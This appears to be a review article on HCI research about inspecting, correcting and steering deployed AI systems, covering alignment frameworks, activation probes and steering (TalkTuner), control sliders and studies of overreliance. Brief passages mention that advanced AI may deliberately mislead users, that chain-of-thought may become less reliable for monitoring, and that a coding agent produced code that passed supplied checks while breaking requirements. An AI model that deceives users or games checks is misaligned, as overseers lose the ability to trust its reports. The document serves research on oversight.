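# Inspecting, Correcting and Steering Deployed AI Systems: Methods and Evidence from Human-Computer Interaction Research

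## Alignment as something people keep doing after deployment

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computers. It combines computer science with the behavioural sciences, and its methods include user experiments, interviews, and design work with the people a system affects. AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to produce the outcomes people intend without undesirable side effects. Much alignment work happens before a system is released, when developers train a model on human judgements of its outputs.

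HCI researchers also study how people inspect a deployed system (see what it has inferred or done), correct it (change something it has wrong) and steer it (direct what it does next). In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) call this interactive alignment, in which the user aligns the system while using it.

"Intend" is ambiguous here, because an assistant might follow a person's literal instructions, what the person meant by them, what the person would want if better informed, or what is good for the person. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) criticise researchers for often using the terms for these interchangeably. Terry and colleagues consider only one person working directly with one system towards a specific goal.

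### What training before release leaves open

The standard training recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare outputs, developers fit a reward model to those judgements, and further training pushes the main model towards outputs with a high predicted reward. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, write the objective as

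$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right]$$

where x is a request drawn from a dataset D, y is an output, π is the model with its parameters θ, and r̂ is the learned reward. Everything in the formula concerns one request and one output. It has no term for what passed between this person and this system last week, and the person enters only as a source of labels. Chen and colleagues would score the whole course of the interaction:

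$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T\right], \qquad R_t = r^*(c_t, h_t, m_t \mid \text{history before } t)$$

Here R_t is the reward at step t, which depends on the context c, what the human does (h), what the machine does (m) and everything that came before. The total covers all T steps, so a clarifying question that mildly annoys the user can still be worthwhile, and an answer the user likes at once can be a bad one if it encourages them to stop checking. The formula defines a goal but not how to reach it, since nobody observes the true reward r* directly.

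Terry and colleagues illustrate a limit of scoring single outputs with the example of a user who types "Write me a TODO app" into a coding assistant. The request leaves out the programming language, the platform and nearly all the features. Better training can improve the assistant's guess at what most people mean by those words, but it cannot provide the details this user left out.

*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) observes that users may find out what they want only when they see what the system produces, and that their goals shift as they keep using it. For example, a to-do list that began as a private one may later have to work for a family. *Alignment Games* (2026) argues that words such as "clear" and "professional" are also hard to define in advance, because their meaning depends on the situation, earlier decisions and the people involved.

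Testing before release has a similar gap. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes deployed behaviour as a function B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), S is the scaffolding around the model (prompt, memory, tools, interface) and C is the context of use. The paper gives the example of two clinical assistants that a test of the weights alone cannot distinguish, because both use the same weights. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other's scaffold requires the patient's history, medications and allergies first.

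The same paper reports an audit in which two trained outside coders scored 16 well-known benchmarks on eight aspects of interaction. No benchmark measured whether an output helps the user check it, and only one earned even partial credit for measuring the user's control over how the model reaches its answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues took several of the eight aspects from HCI papers, including the one by Terry and colleagues, and they concede that starting from different literature would have produced a different audit. The audit shows gaps in what these benchmarks measure, but it is no evidence that current systems lack these properties.

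### From two gulfs to three

HCI had terms for this kind of problem long before language models. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) described two gaps between a person's goals and a machine, usually known as Norman's gulfs. The gulf of execution lies between what someone wants and the commands the machine accepts. Designers bridge it by making the commands match how the person thinks about the task. The gulf of evaluation runs the other way, from the machine's state to the person's goals, and a display bridges it by making what has happened easy to see and interpret.

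A programmer who writes the to-do app by hand crosses both gulfs many times an hour, turning "I want to tick things off" into code and then running the program to see whether ticking works. With an AI assistant, the person describes the outcome and the assistant chooses the operations. Terry and colleagues argue that this change calls for three kinds of alignment, each with its own gulf.

Specification alignment is agreement on what the system should do. Given a brief request for an app, the assistant might first show how it interprets the request, for example as an app in JavaScript and HTML in which users can add and delete items. The person can then ask for due dates before the assistant writes any code. This check can also come during or after the work. For code, a late check is often fine because editing a nearly right result may take no more effort than perfecting the request. The check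 should come first when actions are expensive, unsafe or irreversible.

Process alignment is agreement on how the system should do the task. The assistant might list the libraries and coding style it will use, and the person might object, or might want to write part of the app to learn programming. The process gulf arises because the machine follows different steps than a person would and represents the material differently along the way. Image generators that start from random noise are an extreme case.

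Terry and colleagues describe a "surrogate process", a simplified stand-in for the AI's own process that people can read and edit. They cite a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues that generates code, translates it into plain-language steps, and regenerates the code when the user edits the steps. The translation is deterministic, which matters because the steps then come from the code itself rather than from a second model output. Participants in a user study found the steps useful for understanding and debugging.

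Evaluation alignment is agreement on whether the result is what the person wanted. Terry and colleagues distinguish verifying an output from understanding it, which is harder. A novice can verify that tasks appear and disappear by running the to-do app in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Understanding a few hundred lines of code may require comments, a diagram, or a written explanation suited to the reader's level.

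The new gulfs correspond roughly to Norman's. The specification gulf matches his gulf of execution, and the gap in evaluation alignment, called the "validation gulf", matches his gulf of evaluation. The process gulf relates to both, since seeing how a result was produced also helps users judge it. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) divides the difficulty differently, into not knowing what the model can do, not knowing how to phrase the request, and not knowing what output to expect or how to judge it.

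Terry and colleagues do not want full agreement before every action, because that would make the assistant tedious to use. They also doubt that design can fully close these gulfs for very advanced systems. A general-purpose model may have more uses than any interface can convey, researchers cannot yet interpret what happens inside large networks, and users may be unable to check some outputs.

### Adaptation runs both ways

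The work described so far adapts the system to the person and treats the person as fixed. Shen and colleagues reviewed 411 papers, selected from a pool of 34,213 and dating mainly from 2019 to January 2024, and concluded that researchers mostly treat alignment as a static, one-directional problem. They propose bidirectional alignment instead, which covers both how AI is trained, steered and customised to people's specifications and how people adjust their thinking and behaviour to AI.

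The definition of "aligning humans to AI" includes helping people understand and criticise these systems, so the phrase is unfortunate if it suggests that people should defer to AI. The review also found little research on customising models interactively or on human-in-the-loop evaluation, which was studied far less than automatic evaluation. Both gaps matter directly for deployed systems.

Long and Chilton extend the earlier scheme to cover ongoing use of agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with tools. They keep specification, process and evaluation, and add two parts. One of these, adaptation, concerns what an agent should carry forward from past interactions and what it should leave behind. For example, a person who asked for a bare-bones to-do app may not want the next project to be bare-bones too. An agent could also come to treat a one-time permission as a standing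 one.

Recalibration concerns how people revise their trust, expectations and checking as they learn what the agent can do. People will adapt in any case, but Long and Chilton do not count all adaptation as progress. For example, a user who comes to expect lasting memory from an assistant that does not reliably keep preferences becomes worse at predicting its behavior.

### Where a correction takes hold, and who can make it

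A correction has a scope, the set of cases it applies to. The scope depends largely on where in the system the correction lands.

| Where it lands | Example with the to-do app | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The output | The person edits the code to add due dates | This app only |
| The conversation | The person tells the assistant to avoid outside libraries | Later replies in the same conversation |
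| Stored memory or a written rule | The person saves "always ask which platform I want" | That person's future use, or a whole organisation's if its administrator writes the rule |
| The model's weights | The developer retrains on ratings from many people | Every user of the retrained model |

In Vishwarupe and colleagues' terms, only retraining changes the model (M). Memories and rules belong to the scaffold (S), so the same model with a different scaffold may not show the correction. A correction can apply too narrowly or too broadly. Someone who fixes the code by hand will find the same omission in the next app, while a preference for due dates trained into the weights would affect people who never wanted them.

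*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observes that most end users have little influence over how developers build these models. Users can sometimes fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, but this is demanding. Personal memory stores are a lighter option.

Feedback used to update a model's weights usually comes from paid annotators working through an interface. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) argues that alignment researchers wrongly treat that interface as an implementation detail. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so the screen layout affected how much training data each ranking produced.

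Besides the user, there is the operator, the organisation that deploys the system and sets its rules. The system also affects people who never use it. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The doctor can edit a note and the hospital can change the settings, but the patient it describes may have no way to correct anything.

### Four levels of outcome

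"It gave users more control" can mean several things, and studies differ in which of them they measure. Four levels of outcome are worth keeping apart:

- **Felt control:** the person reports being in charge of the assistant.
- **Understanding:** the person can predict what the assistant will do with the next request.
- **Changed behaviour:** the next app does include due dates, where without the correction it would not have.
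- **Lasting, endorsed change:** months later the due dates still appear, and the person, having lived with them, still wants them.

Feeling in control of an AI system is a poor guide to whether a user understands it. Hutchins and colleagues treated the "directness" of an interface as a feeling and attributed part of it to the user's adaptation. Practice alone can make an assistant feel manageable. A display that looks informative does not guarantee understanding either. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which explanations that developers had judged effective did not help people detect a model's errors.

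Understanding, in turn, need not change any behaviour. A person may know perfectly well that the assistant forgets due dates and have no instruction that cures it. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran 180 test conversations with three models and four scaffolds, one of which told the model to help the user verify its answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, that scaffold raised the verification score of Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o, a much older model, stayed at 0.33 under every scaffold. An identical written instruction transformed one system and left another where it was. (The coders rated transcripts, so even the perfect score does not establish that real users would catch more errors.)

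A measured change may also fail to last, or it may last and turn out to be unwelcome. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes people who reinterpreted their preferences, and sometimes rebuilt them, after experiencing what an AI-supported decision led to. A test on the day of the correction would not detect these later shifts. The levels also do not build on one another. Retraining can change a system's behaviour for users who feel no control over it and do not know that anything has changed.

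### The case against the frameworks

Much of this literature consists of frameworks and position papers. Terry and colleagues apply their terms to existing products and research prototypes and report no new experiment. Long and Chilton base their argument on an imagined flight booking. Shi illustrates a reference model with two earlier interfaces. A sceptic can fairly question whether any of these schemes rules anything out. If the to-do app comes out wrong, an analyst can blame the specification gulf or the process gulf after the fact, but can't use either diagnosis to predict which repair will work.

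The frameworks are useful for sorting evidence, but the evidence has to come from studies that measure what systems and people do. One could reply that the field needs concepts before it can run good experiments. A workshop that Chen and colleagues held in September 2025 offers some support for this, since its 70 participants named insufficient theory of human-AI interaction more often than any other barrier. But that finding also counts against the frameworks, because several of them already existed by then.

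A more serious limit is that Terry and colleagues explicitly restrict their coverage of malicious or deceptive AI, AI safety, and specification gaming (a system satisfying the letter of its objective through a loophole). They call these topics critical but restrict them because they focus on end users pursuing a specific goal, one cycle of input, execution and output at a time.

That is a reasonable limit for a paper, but the whole scheme still assumes that the assistant describes its process truthfully. When the assistant lists the libraries it will use, for example, process alignment works only if the list is true. Shen and colleagues consider that advanced systems may deliberately mislead people, and suggest comparing a model's behaviour with signals from inside its network, much as a polygraph compares a person's answers with their pulse. Without such a check, a user who doubts the assistant's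 account has to inspect the code itself or an independent record of which files changed.

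## Showing people what the system has inferred and why it acted

Besides code and file records, an interface can show a doubtful user the inputs the system used, the reasons it states, the history of its actions, or its internal state. If someone asked a chatbot how to get to Hawaii and it listed only flights with a connection, they would learn quite different things from each of these displays.

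The inputs are all the text that reached the model: the question, the earlier conversation, the operator's instructions, any retrieved web pages, and any saved notes about the user (which some commercial assistants list on a memory page). Someone looking through them might find an old note about a tight budget, but couldn't tell whether the note affected the response or what the model had inferred from everything else. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games, that can shift later recommendations in line with their demographic associations, even though the transcript doesn't show the model's inference.

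Some tools highlight the inputs that supposedly mattered most, and people tend to read the highlighting as an explanation. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which users assumed that highlighted regions caused the model's output, even though the model did not rely on them. It also cites a finding that some highlighting methods produce similar images whether or not the model has learned anything.

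An action history lists what the system did, such as the searches it ran and the files it changed. Here it might show that the chatbot never searched for direct flights. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) writes in its *Technical primer* that people can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies by examining a system's actions, outputs and other evidence. For an agent that sends email or edits files, an action history may be the display to build first, since a wrong action does harm regardless of why the agent took it.

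A complete message history can still leave out the inferences behind it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people who had chatted with a bot called Day for a month went through their whole message history with a researcher. Later in the interview, the researchers revealed psychological profiles that the system had used throughout the month. They could do this because they had built the profiles as a separate component. An inference inside a neural network is harder to extract, so it is tempting to ask the system what it inferred instead.

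### Why a system's own reasons are weak evidence

A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. This process does not guarantee that the explanation matches the computation that produced the answer. The training text also contains many respectable reasons for recommending a connecting flight, so the chatbot may mention price or availability when its recommendation was actually based on an inference about the user's income.

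*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that models give convincing but spurious accounts of their reasoning. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to read a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, and extract what the model has inferred about its user. The decoders did this better than asking the model directly, and they also predicted how the model would behave after targeted changes to its internals.

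A stated reason is still worth something as a hypothesis. If the chatbot blames the budget, the user can remove the budget from the request and ask again. If the direct flights stay missing, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. (HCI researchers separate soundness, meaning that an explanation is true to the system, from completeness, meaning that it covers everything relevant.)

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect this reasoning to become less reliable for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

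### TalkTuner: reading the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues displayed a chatbot's internal state to its users. Their prototype, TalkTuner, put a dashboard beside the chat window to show what the chatbot had inferred about the person typing. The prototype is now dated, since it ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from 2023, but its method is simple enough to follow from start to finish, and later work still builds on it.

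The team chose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and split each into categories. Those for age included "child", "adolescent", "adult" and "older adult". To find where the model encodes these attributes, they needed conversations with users whose attributes were known. No suitable dataset existed, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to role-play users of each type and generated 13,900 conversations averaging 7.5 turns.

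As a check, GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the text. Its guesses matched the intended labels for 88% of the age conversations, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It could not reliably judge education unless it was stated in the conversation. The team dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

Next they trained linear probes. After the user's last message they appended the sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is" and recorded the activations at its final token. At each layer of this model those activations form a list of 5,120 numbers, X. A probe turns the list into a probability:

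$$p_\theta(X) = \sigma(\langle X, \theta \rangle)$$

The probe has one learned weight in θ for each number in X. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, θ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far X lies along it. Each probe separates one category from the others, for example "older adult" from every other age group.

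On conversations held back from training, the best reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which suggests that the probes were detecting something the model had computed, not just the user's words. These results do not show that the model uses this information when it answers.

### From a gauge to a control

Lincroft and colleagues explain that reading a model's activations shows what information it represents, and that changing them shows which of that information it uses. For example, a model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" may switch to "Paris" when someone copies in activations from a run about the Eiffel Tower. The switch is evidence that the copied activations carry information the model uses to answer.

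Chen, Wu and colleagues tested their probes by intervention too. They moved the activations x along a chosen direction v with strength N:

$$\hat{x} + N\hat{v}$$

The researchers also trained separate control probes to find directions for steering, although the obvious choice for v is the direction that best predicts the attribute. They trained these probes on the same conversations, but used the activations at the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence. At that point the model is about to answer a request, and the researchers hypothesize that the variety of requests makes these directions better for steering.

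For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steering one towards each end of the attribute (college education and some schooling, for instance), with N = 8 in layers 20 to 29. They counted an intervention as successful if GPT-4 could tell which answer went with which kind of user.

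| Attribute | Steering success, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Best reading accuracy, control probe | Best reading accuracy, reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Education | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

On all four attributes, the control probes were better for steering but slightly less accurate for reading. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports a similar split for features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate components. Features that respond to a concept in the input were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they looked relevant. A dashboard that uses the same signal to display an attribute and to let people change it may therefore show the attribute accurately but give people little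 control over it.

The success rates are high, but guessing would score 0.5, and the test compared opposite extremes. It does not show that an intervention changed only what it should. In the Hawaii example, which comes from this work, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. A user who adjusts that setting to get cheaper suggestions would therefore get different information about which flights exist. TalkTuner displays an alert when a control is active, but the alert does not show which facts in the answer have changed.

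### Nineteen people and a dashboard

TalkTuner's dashboard showed the top category for each attribute with a confidence percentage, and users could override it by "pinning" a category. The 19 participants used a plain chat window, then the dashboard without controls, then the full version. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, and the researchers randomised which task went with which interface.

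After six turns, the inferences were right 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. The researchers had not asked participants about their socioeconomic status, so they could not check the inferences about it. Across all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

The 19 participants were 11 women and 8 men. All held degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, 16 were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. "College and beyond" was therefore the right answer on education for everyone, and "adult" was the right answer on age for nearly everyone. The 78% figure is weak evidence of how well the dashboard would work for children or for older people without degrees.

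The dashboard could also be wrong about the user while correctly showing what the chatbot had inferred. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the system had classified him as female. The dashboard succeeded as an inspection tool here because it revealed the inference behind the bad advice. The 78% figure measures only how often the dashboard was right about the user.

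Participants used the controls to try out other identities. One, who was planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low and got an eight-day trip. Three found that answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male. Participants trusted the chatbot more when its inferences were correct, and often trusted it less when they uncovered stereotypes. Five said that seeing the inferences was uncomfortable, and one said that people with little money might not like having to tell the chatbot so.

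TalkTuner's evidence is stronger for changed behaviour than for the other three levels of outcome because it used 120 test questions, although GPT-4 judged the results. In the participants' own conversations, only their ratings measured whether the controls improved the advice. The evidence for felt control comes mainly from interviews. On the questionnaire, people strongly wanted to see the user model (6.11 out of 7) and to use the control buttons (6.00), but the questionnaire did not measure how much in control they felt.

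The evidence that people understood the chatbot is weaker still. They clearly discovered things about it, but no task required them to predict its next answer. The researchers did not test for lasting change, since each person took part in only one session.

### Newer models and messier signals

Researchers have since applied parts of TalkTuner's method to other models. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reuses its appended sentence to probe several models when a user introduces themselves and again after one, three and six further rounds of conversation. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization* finds an internal signal whose size tracks how far demographic cues shift a model's recommendations. Removing the signal while the model writes can suppress the shift, but only for some models and attributes. A correction button built on this technique would need separate testing for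 each model and attribute.

A label for an inferred group can also hide differences between cues that affect the model's behaviour. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that different cues to the same group change a model's behaviour in different ways, partly because each cue comes with other features of language. A display might show "older adult, 80%" whether the user mentioned grandchildren or used an old-fashioned phrase, even though the model may respond differently to the two.

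The more practical obstacle is that reading activations requires access to the model's internals. Outside researchers therefore work with open models, often small ones. Only the developer of a closed commercial model could add such a dashboard to it or give others the access to do so.

### Do people understand more when they can see inside?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on reverse-engineering neural networks, suggests that dashboards could help end users decide how much to trust a system. Controlled tests have so far found little evidence of this.

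Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. About half saw a chart predicting its personality before they talked to it. To make the chart, the researchers had the model answer questions under opposing instructions (be empathetic, be detached) and subtracted one set of average activations from the other, which gave a direction b for each trait. They scored a participant's instructions by how far the activations a at the final token lay along that direction:

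$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

People liked the chart and rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, but it did not measurably change what they did. They wrote about as many versions of their instructions as the control group (1.64 against 1.58 on average), and their chatbots scored about the same on every trait. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

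People who saw the chart trusted the chatbot more than those who did not (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues treat this as an effect of the display, but the evidence is weak because this was the only significant result among ten questionnaire comparisons, and the change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ reliably between the groups. Even if the effect is real, it may not be a benefit, since these people trusted the chatbot more without showing any sign of understanding it better.

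The study also found that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits. For example, they expected more honesty and less sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) than the scores indicated. However, the study compared their expectations with activation scores, not the chatbot's replies, and the hallucination score correlated only weakly with the level the researchers had asked for (R² = 0.34, against 0.73 to 0.90 for the five best traits). Karny and colleagues suggest that the task might also have been too easy for the chart to matter, because most sensible instructions produce an acceptable support chatbot.

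Lincroft and colleagues tested people's knowledge after randomly assigning them to one of two tools. PatchLens, the team's own browser tool, lets non-experts translate each layer's state into its nearest words and drag a state from one prompt into another. The other tool, Transformer Explainer, is an interactive guide to how language models are built. Among the 61 people analysed, the PatchLens group answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions correctly, compared with 8.66 for the other group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The result is therefore inconclusive, but a large advantage for PatchLens can be ruled out.

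Participants' ratings of their own understanding differed slightly in the opposite direction. The PatchLens group rated their ability to explain the material at 3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.30 in the comparison group, but this difference was also inconclusive. The PatchLens group explored more, with 21 of 32 writing a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29. This is useful in an inspection tool because a person with a real complaint has to test their own case rather than the tutorial's.

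Another approach is to have a second AI explain the display. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) use a model that handles both images and text to describe technical charts in ordinary language. They found no significant correlation between people's prior experience with language models and their comprehension scores, and take this as a sign that the descriptions helped novices. This evidence is indirect, since the lack of correlation could also mean that the experts found the charts hard. A model also wrote these descriptions, so someone has to check them against the charts.

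### Sliders connected to the model's internals

Giving people a control produces clearer benefits, though not always the expected ones. In *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025), 14 people planned outings, gifts and meals with a 9-billion-parameter model. One version had a slider for a preference, such as budget versus luxury, that adjusted the model's activations much as TalkTuner did. Another set the strength of the preference beforehand from people's choices between pairs of answers, and a third inferred it from their messages. The baseline was ordinary prompting.

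With the slider, the replies matched the preferences people had stated in advance moderately well (a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.11 for prompting alone). People did not report significantly more control with any of the steering interfaces than with prompting, so a satisfaction survey alone would have missed the main benefit, which was the closer match to their stated preferences.

The interview comments help to explain the flat ratings. Some participants wanted to control the slider themselves and others preferred to let the system decide, so averaging their ratings hides both preferences.

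The analysis appears to treat each reply as a separate data point, with several from every person, which makes the sample look larger than 14 people. The version that set its steering strength from paired choices had the highest match (0.59), but that strength had almost no relation to what the replies expressed (0.04). One participant's setting had landed on "budget" by mistake, and they spent the conversation typing requests for luxury, so at least some of the match came from what participants typed.

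*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) uses the model to suggest sliders for revising text. For each writing request, the system generates 30 drafts, finds the main directions along which the drafts' activations vary, and has another model give these directions names such as "Formality" or "Urgency". Sixteen people revised texts with these sliders and with ordinary prompts. With the sliders, median mental demand was 2 instead of 5 on a 7-point scale, and the average task took 3.22 minutes instead of 5.72. People rated their success equally high with both methods. Fifteen of the 16 indicated that they would not have thought of these changes if they had been writing a prompt themselves.

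Nine people felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompts, so here too less effort did not mean more control. The full system also accepts typed instructions, but participants were told to rely on the sliders in that condition, which probably lowered the score. People were also lukewarm on whether a slider changed only what its label described, with a median rating of 4.5 out of 7. Thirteen of the 16 used a view that marks every difference between the old draft and the new one. In the Hawaii example, a view like that would have marked the changed claim about direct flights.

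Neither study shows that the benefit comes from changing the model's internals. A slider that rewrote the prompt in the background might feel just as easy to use, but neither study tested one. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge this gap and offer a small comparison of slider labels alone. Eight other people, who did not move any sliders, chose between DimSteer's sets of sliders and sets proposed by GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chatbot. These participants preferred DimSteer's sets in 21 of 32 choices.

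## Whether people notice the errors they are meant to correct

A marked-up draft or an action history is useful only to someone who notices an error in it. A traveller who reads in a chatbot's answer that Hawaii has no direct flights will not correct the chatbot unless they doubt the claim. HCI researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

In everyday use, most replies to a chatbot show no sign of doubt. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with commercial chatbots. When users replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, they asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. This figure does not measure how often people notice errors, because the researchers did not judge which answers were right, and the logs leave out clicks on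 sources and searches elsewhere. The answers also gave people little to check, since only 1.33% contained a written web address, although 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other authority.

Researchers have to plant errors to measure whether people detect them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks and a coding agent. In 71 cases, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

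Participants did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to look again. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. The supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all 71 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 and recognised what it meant in 30.

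People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people.

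### Together, but worse than the better one alone

Many experiments compare a person working with an AI system against each working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 effect sizes. Their measure, Hedges' g, expresses a difference between two average scores in standard deviations:

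$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}} - \bar{x}_{\text{alone}}}{s}$$

Here s is the pooled standard deviation and J is a small correction for sample size. On average, people and AI together scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone (95% interval for the difference −0.39 to −0.07).

When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One study in the pool used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who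 are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

Most of those experiments predate current language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, repeats their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. It reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 effect sizes included a measurement of AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The human audits of the agents' work were small, so some codings may be wrong, but the earlier analysis found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies.

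### Explanations make people agree more

Evidence is mixed on whether having the AI explain its output helps. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The 2026 analysis found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation.

People can make that gain without spotting more errors. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. When its answer was right and came without sources, an explanation raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2%. Explanations also raised agreement with wrong answers. If an assistant is usually right, explanations like these will improve its users' scores without making them better at catching its mistakes.

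Showing people the model itself can make them worse at noticing its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, nearly all with a model's help. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions for the key apartments, but only some saw the formula behind them. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

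People who saw a short formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But in the first two experiments, people who saw a formula corrected the inflated price less than those who saw only the prediction. The researchers attribute this to the extra numbers distracting people from the unusual apartment.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with a total of 731 people that may clarify when explanations do help. In those studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. A link to a good source can meet that condition. In a smaller study before the 308-person experiment, participants answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in 7 of those cases they had checked its sources.

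### Remedies and their price

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The researchers tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

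When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with ordinary explanations and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with the forcing designs. However, people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

Across all questions, the forcing designs did not significantly improve accuracy (57% correct, compared with 56%), which suggests that people also rejected some good advice. Participants rated these designs as more complex. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 outputs also adds up to more than eight hours. The benefit may not extend to other work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric violence risk, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

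Asking for a first judgement did seem to help with the apartments. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they encountered the model, so they had a second estimate for each one. Those who saw the model's formula were then no worse at correcting the model than those who didn't.

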